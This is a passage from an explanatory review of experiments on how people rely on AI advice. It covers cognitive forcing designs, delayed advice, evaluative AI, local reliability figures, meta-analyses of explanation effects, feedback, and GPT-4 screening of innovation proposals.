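A ward manager who reads the software's suggestion first may never examine the schedule closely. One remedy is to change when the advice appears. Hospitals have tried to interrupt hasty diagnoses with checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", an approach called *cognitive forcing*. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice. They suspected that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general opinion of how good the AI is.

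### The nutrition experiment

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from about ten options, then chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate. For example, it might suggest replacing the carrots instead of the rice.

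With ordinary explanations, people immediately saw the AI's suggested replacements, each with its carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity. One version also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three forcing designs delayed the same explanations. In one, people decided alone and could revise their answer after seeing the advice. In another, they waited 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed the image. In the third, they saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

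The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The middle row is an estimate from the other two.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time with ordinary explanations and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because it rose 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong but fell about 5 points on the rest. If people reacted the same way to a better AI, the forcing designs would lower their overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time.

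The forcing designs probably made people somewhat better at choosing when to use the AI's advice, as well as more likely to ignore it. If people with ordinary explanations had ignored the AI on a random 46% of meals, and done as well on those as people without AI, they would have been right on 27% of the meals it got wrong, the same as with the forcing designs. But they would have been right on only 57% of the meals it got right, compared with about 67% for the forcing designs. This estimate combines several uncertain averages. Even with the forcing designs, people were right much less often on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had never seen its advice.

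The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than waiting for the advice or asking for it.

### Who liked the designs and who gained

Participants found the forcing designs more complex than ordinary explanations. They also trusted them slightly less and were slightly less willing to use them, but only the difference in complexity was significant. Across all the designs, people who liked and trusted the system less did better on the meals the AI got wrong. A company that chose a design by its user ratings could therefore pick one that leads users to accept more of the AI's mistakes.

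Buçinca and colleagues also measured participants' *need for cognition*, or how much they enjoy effortful thinking, and split them into a higher and a lower half. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct answers (both the ingredient and its replacement) from 2% to 11% in the higher half and from 3% to 6% in the lower half. Only the first increase was significant. The researchers warn that forcing designs could widen the gap between the two groups.

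The evidence for asking users to decide before they see the advice is mixed. On the choice of ingredient alone, the two groups gained about equally, one rising from 8% to 29% and the other from 9% to 26%. The people who enjoy effortful thinking were the ones who liked the forcing designs significantly less than ordinary explanations.

### Withholding part of the explanation

De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, gave people only part of an explanation so that they would have to think about the rest. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

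This counts against withholding information, at least when users can check the full explanation. Anyone can add up the distances along a proposed path, so hiding some of the reasoning may make checking harder. This fits the idea that people check more when checking takes less effort. People who enjoy effortful thinking again benefited more. In a later paper, *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), de Jong adds that participants engaged with partial explanations when they felt able to reason for themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI.

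### Delayed advice about faces

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same man. Their AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. None of their three experiments found a significant difference in overall accuracy between delayed advice and advice shown from the start.

In the first, with 80 people, participants could ask for the AI's answer, and did so for 27% of pairs. They were slightly less accurate when the AI was right than if they always saw its answer, and somewhat more accurate when it was wrong, though the latter difference was not significant. They followed advice more often when they had asked for it, probably because they asked when they were unsure, so making advice optional offers little protection when people most need help.

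In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could ask for a score showing how similar the faces were. They asked for the score on 20% of the wrong answers and 12% of the right ones, so their suspicions had some basis. But when they asked for it, they were also more likely to reject right answers.

The third experiment, with 86 people, showed the AI's answer only if it contradicted the participant's first decision. The published percentages imply these results:

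| | Advice from the start | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 71.7% | 62.4% |
| Correct overall | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but also make people reject more good advice. That describes the first experiment fairly well, but in the third, people ended up with the AI's wrong answer more often when they decided first than when they saw the advice from the start. People who saw the AI contradict them wrongly gave in only 16% of the time, but that figure leaves out cases where they had already made the same mistake as the AI. This happened in 26% of the cases the AI got wrong, and because the software then showed them nothing, their answer stood.

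### When deciding first backfires

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, isolated the effect of deciding first. They asked 298 people to predict whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. The AI was right about 11 of the students. Some participants saw its prediction immediately, while others saw it only after making their own. Half of each group also saw the three facts that best supported the AI's prediction.

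Deciding first made people more likely to agree with the AI when it was wrong, with odds about 1.6 times as high. If people shown the prediction from the start accepted half of the wrong ones, those who decided first would accept about 61%. Overall agreement with the AI rose slightly, but not significantly, so deciding first seems to have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Explanations were associated with higher trust ratings only among people who decided first, and did not significantly change over-reliance in either group.

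The conflict with the nutrition experiment may come from how easy the mistakes were to see. Without AI, people found the right ingredient in about half of the meals the AI got wrong, although there were about ten to choose from. A wrong prediction about a student can look reasonable, so people with only a tentative first guess have little reason to resist it. The nutrition result also combines people who decided first with people who had to wait for the advice or ask for it. Spillner's participants all saw the same four mistakes and had no bonus for accuracy, so the increase in over-reliance might not carry over to other tasks. In the skin-disease experiments, whether people decided before or after seeing the advice made almost no difference to final accuracy.

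### Evidence for and against each option

All these designs eventually recommend an answer. Miller proposed in 2023 that software should stop recommending answers. Under this approach, called *evaluative AI*, the software would narrow the options to the most likely ones and let the user look up the evidence for and against each.

Consider a patient with a painful, swollen calf. A conventional program might say "blood clot" and list the reasons. An evaluative one would offer two possibilities:

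| | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Blood clot | Recent operation, swelling in one leg | Pain began suddenly during a run |
| Torn muscle | Pain began suddenly during a run | No bruise |

The doctor could ask exactly when the pain started, look again for a bruise, or order a scan. A doctor shown only "blood clot" and the reasons for it might never learn about the run. The approach would not help if the list left out the right diagnosis, which Spitzer and colleagues feared could happen with the lists they showed radiologists.

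Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested part of the proposal with 375 people in Germany. Each estimated the probability that four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age, education and working hours. The measure of performance was the Brier score:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here *pᵢ* is the estimated probability, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the person earned more than the median and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. An estimate of 80% scores 0.04 if the person earned more and 0.64 if not. An estimate of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

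People who could press two buttons to see the evidence for and against had the worst average score, 0.230. People without AI scored 0.200, and people who saw only the AI's probability scored 0.173. The differences among the five groups were not significant. Taken alone, the gap between 0.230 and 0.173 would arise by chance about twice in a thousand experiments, but it is the largest of ten comparisons. There is no sign that evaluative AI helped. It also took about ten seconds longer per person than the AI's probability alone, and 34 of the 91 people who used it did not open all the evidence.

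This was only a partial test of Miller's idea, which he intended for important and infrequent decisions. There were only two possible answers, so the software could not narrow the options. The evidence came from SHAP values, which do not show whether a fact was a good reason for an answer. Users could also guess the model's answer by comparing the two sets of bars, so showing both sides did not entirely remove the recommendation.

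Kornowicz describes an experiment by Le and colleagues with the opposite result. Participants classified house prices as low, medium or high from six facts, and seeing evidence for each option improved their decisions without slowing them down. That task had fewer facts to weigh, and some of the evidence was visible without clicking.

### How the AI did on similar cases

A user may not need to know why the AI gave an answer if they know how often it is right in similar cases. Suppose a doctor is right about 70% of both younger and older patients, while an AI is right about 90% of younger patients and 50% of older ones. If half the patients are older, the AI is also right 70% of the time overall, so its overall accuracy gives the doctor no reason to prefer either judgement. A doctor who knew the AI's accuracy for each group could follow it for younger patients and ignore it for older ones,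 and would be right 80% of the time.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested such *local reliability information* with 272 participants, who judged whether individuals earned more than $80,000. The researchers trained a second model to predict where the AI made mistakes, and used it to group these individuals. One set of participants saw how often the AI had been right about "similar individuals". The others saw the AI's confidence in each prediction, its overall accuracy of 80%, its prediction alone, or nothing from the AI.

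Everyone judged 40 individuals and learned after each one whether they were right. The AI was wrong about eight, with suitably low confidence and local accuracy figures for four and misleadingly high figures for the other four. The last three columns compare the odds of following the AI with the odds when people saw only its prediction.

| Shown with the prediction | Accuracy | AI right | AI wrong, low figure | AI wrong, high figure |
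|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

People without AI were right 78.0% of the time. Showing people either the AI's confidence or its local accuracy led them to follow more of the right advice and reject more of the wrong advice that came with a low figure. This helped them tell good advice from bad, which showing overall accuracy did not. But both also made people more likely to follow wrong advice that came with a high figure. Across all eight of the AI's mistakes, over-reliance did not change significantly.

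*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), which appears to describe the same experiment for a medical audience, reports that local reliability information was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The 2025 figures do not support this. People who saw this information followed such mistakes more often than people who saw only the prediction, and did not differ significantly from people who saw confidence scores. Overall, local accuracy did no better than confidence scores, and its 2.5-point advantage over the prediction alone could be due to chance.

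Participants did not report understanding the AI any better when they had this information. Gurney and colleagues suggest that people learn when to rely on an AI through exposure rather than explanation. The experiment did not test this, because every group with AI had the same amount of practice and feedback. It showed that people can use advice more selectively without feeling that they understand the system better.

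Plain descriptions of an AI's weaknesses can have a similar effect. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports that telling people which kinds of cases an AI often got wrong led them to override some of those errors. The more consistent effect was greater reliance on the AI in other cases, where it was more accurate.

### Choosing when to slow people down

Of these designs, case-by-case reliability figures have the best evidence for helping people tell right advice from wrong, because they increased reliance on right advice and reduced reliance on some of the wrong advice. Forcing people to think had less consistent results. It probably helped people tell right advice from wrong in the nutrition task, but an optional advice button for face matching mostly reduced use of the AI, and deciding first made people worse at judging predictions about students.

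Software could combine the two approaches to reduce the burden on users, showing most advice immediately and asking for an independent decision only when the AI's record on similar cases is poor. Both Buçinca and colleagues and Spillner and colleagues suggest this selective approach, but neither tested it. It would still miss mistakes in cases where the AI's record looks good.

Selective use would also save time. A 30-second wait before each of 100 decisions adds 50 minutes to a working day. De Jong warns that employers may not tolerate such delays, and that people may learn to click through repeated prompts without thinking. Most research on forcing designs covers a single session, so it cannot show how soon people might start doing this.

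## What the pooled experiments show

Experiments on explanations often produce conflicting results, partly because many are too small to detect a modest effect. A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. Researchers set rules for which experiments to include, calculate the effect in each, and average the effects.

Accuracy on mazes and accuracy on loan decisions are not directly comparable, so meta-analyses usually convert each result into a *standardized mean difference*:

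$$g=\frac{\text{average score with explanations}-\text{average score without}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The standard deviation measures how much participants' scores vary within a group. If explanations raise average accuracy from 70% to 72% and the standard deviation is 10 points, *g* is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

The average gives more weight to more precise experiments:

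$$\text{pooled effect}=\frac{\sum_i w_i g_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{v_i+\tau^2}$$

Here *vᵢ* is the uncertainty due to chance in experiment *i*, and *τ²* is how much the true effect varies between experiments. Suppose *τ²* is 0.01, a small experiment finds an effect of 0.3 with *v* = 0.04, and a larger one finds no effect with *v* = 0.01. Their weights are 20 and 50, so the pooled effect is 6/70, or about 0.09.

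### Explanations compared with predictions alone

Haag (2026) found the same effect in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* when comparing explanations with prediction-only support. The meta-analysis covers 33 studies from 27 articles, all with tasks that have right and wrong answers.

| Comparison | Pooled effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations vs no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
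| AI with explanations vs prediction only | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| The same, without the high-risk studies | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

Most of the benefit seems to come from the AI's answers rather than its explanations. In an earlier meta-analysis of nine articles, Schemmer and colleagues found a similarly small and statistically non-significant effect of explanations.

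Studies count as high-risk if, for example, the researchers do not report how they assigned people to groups, or drop many participants afterwards. A researcher who excludes people for answering too quickly might remove more of those who ignored the explanations, which would make explanations look better. But only four of the 33 studies were high-risk, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. In the comparison with no support, the low-risk studies had the larger effects.

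The effects of the three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the effect of feature attributions was significantly different from zero.

The average effect is small, but effects in individual settings could be large in either direction. Across the 68 comparisons with prediction-only support, Haag attributes about half of the variation in results to real differences rather than chance. If the comparisons were all equally precise, the true effect in most settings would fall between about −0.35 and 0.5. Removing the five most extreme results eliminated most of the variation and left the average at 0.10. Haag concludes that a few unusual conditions caused most of the inconsistency, but removing the most extreme results makes almost any set of experiments look more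 consistent.

The meta-analysis also leaves out a lot of relevant research. Haag excluded experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, as in the melanoma, brain-tumour and fetal-age studies. The three types of explanation did not include prose written by language models, so the results provide little evidence about chatbots.

### What 0.09 means in percentage points

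Converting the effect of 0.09 into percentage points of accuracy requires a standard deviation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people each judged whether 16 used cars were overpriced. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 11.5 percentage points. If accuracy varied as much between people in other experiments, an effect of 0.09 would be about 1 point, or one more correct decision in every 100, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.8 points. The 0.52 advantage over no support would be about 6 points.

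The conversion is rough because the standard deviation depends on how many decisions each person makes. If someone has a 64% chance of being right about each car, luck alone gives their score over 16 cars a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, which can account for essentially all the variation in Mishra and colleagues' experiment. Over 64 cars, luck would produce a standard deviation of only 6 points, and 0.09 standard deviations would be about half a point.

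Another weakness of the standardized mean difference is that it depends on how many decisions each person makes. If everyone were equally skilled, a 2-point gain would be an effect of 0.17 with 16 decisions per person and 0.33 with 64. Some of the differences between studies may therefore come from the length of the test.

### What an average of accuracy leaves out

Haag pooled accuracy, which can rise while error recovery falls, as in the invented example with 100 yes-or-no cases. Two explanations with opposite effects on error recovery can even have the same effect on accuracy. Suppose an AI is right in 75 of 100 such cases:

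| | Right advice followed (of 75) | Wrong advice rejected (of 25) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Explanation A | 64 | 7 | 71 |
| Explanation B | 60 | 11 | 71 |

A and B would look equally good in a meta-analysis of accuracy, but if the AI were right in only half of the cases, A would do harm and B would still help. Haag did not have the data to test whether the effect of explanations depends on the AI's accuracy.

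Mishra and colleagues separated the two kinds of reliance. Participants saw each car's photographs and specifications, along with advice from GPT-5.1 that was correct for 75% of the cars. Half also saw a prose explanation. Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, which raised the probability by about 2.9 percentage points. The standardized mean difference was 0.25, nearly three times Haag's average, but its interval runs from about zero to 0.5, so the two results are compatible.

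With explanations, people followed right advice 74.6% of the time instead of 69.9%. They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time instead of 40.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Per 100 cars, they accepted about four more recommendations and made about 2.9 more correct decisions. Accepting four of the otherwise rejected recommendations at random would have produced about 1.6 of that gain, since most of the advice people rejected was right. The other 1.3 might reflect slightly better judgement about when to follow the AI, but the experiment was too small to tell.

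The researchers also tested a different kind of transparency. They asked GPT-5.1 to judge each car three times, from the photographs, from the specifications, and from both. Half of the participants saw all three verdicts, and the rest saw only the combined one. Seeing all three made people follow right advice more often but reject wrong advice less often. They rejected it 35.8% of the time, compared with 41.9% for people who saw only the combined verdict. People followed the AI more when the photographs and specifications led to the same verdict, but did not become more cautious when they led to different ones.

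Mishra and colleagues call agreement between the verdicts a persuasive cue. They had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its verdicts agreed, but participants could not have known this. Outside the experiment, two verdicts based on different evidence probably are more reliable when they agree, so participants had some reason to take agreement as a good sign. It is more worrying that they did not react to disagreement, because a conflict between the photographs and the specifications is an obvious reason to look at the car again.

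### When people and AI do better together

All four groups in the used-car experiment did worse than the AI alone, with 62 to 67% of their answers right compared with the AI's 75%. This result is common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone, person or AI (effect size 0.23, interval 0.07 to 0.39).

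The combination of person and AI beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI to begin with, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. As AI improves, more tasks will probably move into the second group.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. The last column shows how accurate a perfect reviewer would be if the person and the AI made mistakes independently.

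| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Perfect reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

In both tasks, people working with the AI could have scored about 15 points higher than the better of the two did alone. They scored 9 points higher on the bird task but 4 points lower on the hotel review task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. This would explain why explanations so often fail to help people who cannot do the task themselves, although an average across different experiments cannot prove it.

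Neither explanations from the AI nor displays of its confidence significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers focus less on both and more on how people and AI divide the work. Their evidence on explanations is less direct than Haag's, since it comes partly from comparing different experiments with different tasks. It also cannot rule out that explanations help in some circumstances and harm in others.

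### Whether feedback makes explanations useful

One such circumstance could be whether people learn if they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results. In a typical study, people made 30 decisions in one session, without practice, and were never told the right answers. Only 10 studies had conditions with feedback.

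Feedback could make even a poor explanation useful. Suppose a loan officer sees which input counted most in each of the AI's recommendations, and later learns which borrowers repaid. The officer may notice that the AI is usually right when missed payments counted most and often wrong when length of residence did. The officer can then use the explanation to judge how reliable a recommendation is, whether or not length of residence is a good reason for refusing a loan.

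The results fit this idea. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 (interval 0.11 to 0.48). With explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, but the interval runs from 0.18 worse to 0.48 better. The estimated difference between the two conditions was 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

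The evidence does not establish Berger and colleagues' conclusion that explanations improve the combined result only when people can use feedback to check the AI's reliability. The figure for explanations with feedback comes from 24 results in at most 10 studies, compared with 148 results for explanations without feedback. No study randomly varied whether people received feedback, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks or more skilled participants. The pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for several such differences one at a time, but several small differences together could still produce it.

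The comparison suggests that feedback helps people who get explanations, but it also leaves open the most useful question, which is whether explanations help people who get feedback. Feedback alone might teach them when to trust the AI. An experiment could settle this by randomly giving people explanations, feedback, both or neither, and measuring their error recovery in later decisions without feedback.

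Even if Berger and colleagues are right, good feedback is rare in many high-stakes decisions. They acknowledge that people learn little from feedback that is late or unreliable. Feedback can also be one-sided. A lender learns whether accepted applicants repay, but not whether refused applicants would have, so a loan officer who follows the AI's wrong refusals would never see the mistake.

### Rejecting good ideas

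Organisations that choose which new ideas to fund face the same problem, because an idea they reject may never get the chance to succeed. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 people screened 48 real proposals. An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), describes the set-up. The proposals came from a global health competition run by MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose, and the screeners decided which ones should go on to the next round. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, assigned at random: without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, or with the recommendation and its reasons.

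Screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those without. Seeing GPT-4's reasons made no difference when it recommended rejecting a proposal for failing a factual requirement. But when it recommended rejection on a matter of opinion, screeners who saw its reasons followed it 12 points more often. This fits the idea that people need to be able to verify an explanation, since a screener can check a factual claim against the application but not an opinion. The effect was similar for experts and other screeners, although "expert" only meant someone connected with MIT Solve, such as an employee, sponsor or reviewer.

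The 2025 conference paper reports that AI recommendations led to better decisions than no AI, with or without reasons, and that adding reasons did not improve decisions further. It says only that the reasons "may" have led screeners to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a newer version makes the stronger claim that explanations led screeners to follow more of the AI's recommendations to reject, "substantially increasing false negatives" (proposals that screeners rejected but an independent expert panel would have advanced). The newer version also reports that only recommendations without reasons improved decisions.

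The finding is plausible, but the 3,002 decisions covered only 48 proposals, with dozens of people judging each one. The panel can have liked only some of the proposals that GPT-4 recommended rejecting, so a few unusually convincing bad explanations could greatly affect the result. The panel's opinion also doesn't prove that a proposal would have succeeded.

According to the newer paper, as quoted by Wright, the explanations replaced "independent verification" with persuasive text. The earlier version had some evidence that some screeners kept checking. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on factual grounds, screeners who clicked more on the page were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had seen its explanation. They may have clicked more because they already disagreed, so this does not show that looking more closely changed their minds.

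An organisation could measure wrongful rejections by sending a random sample of rejected proposals to the next round without telling the reviewers which ones they are. If 5 of 50 such proposals deserved a place, about 100 of every 1,000 rejections would probably be mistakes. Comparing the results for screeners with and without explanations would show whether explanations lead to more mistakes, and the results would give screeners feedback they otherwise never get.
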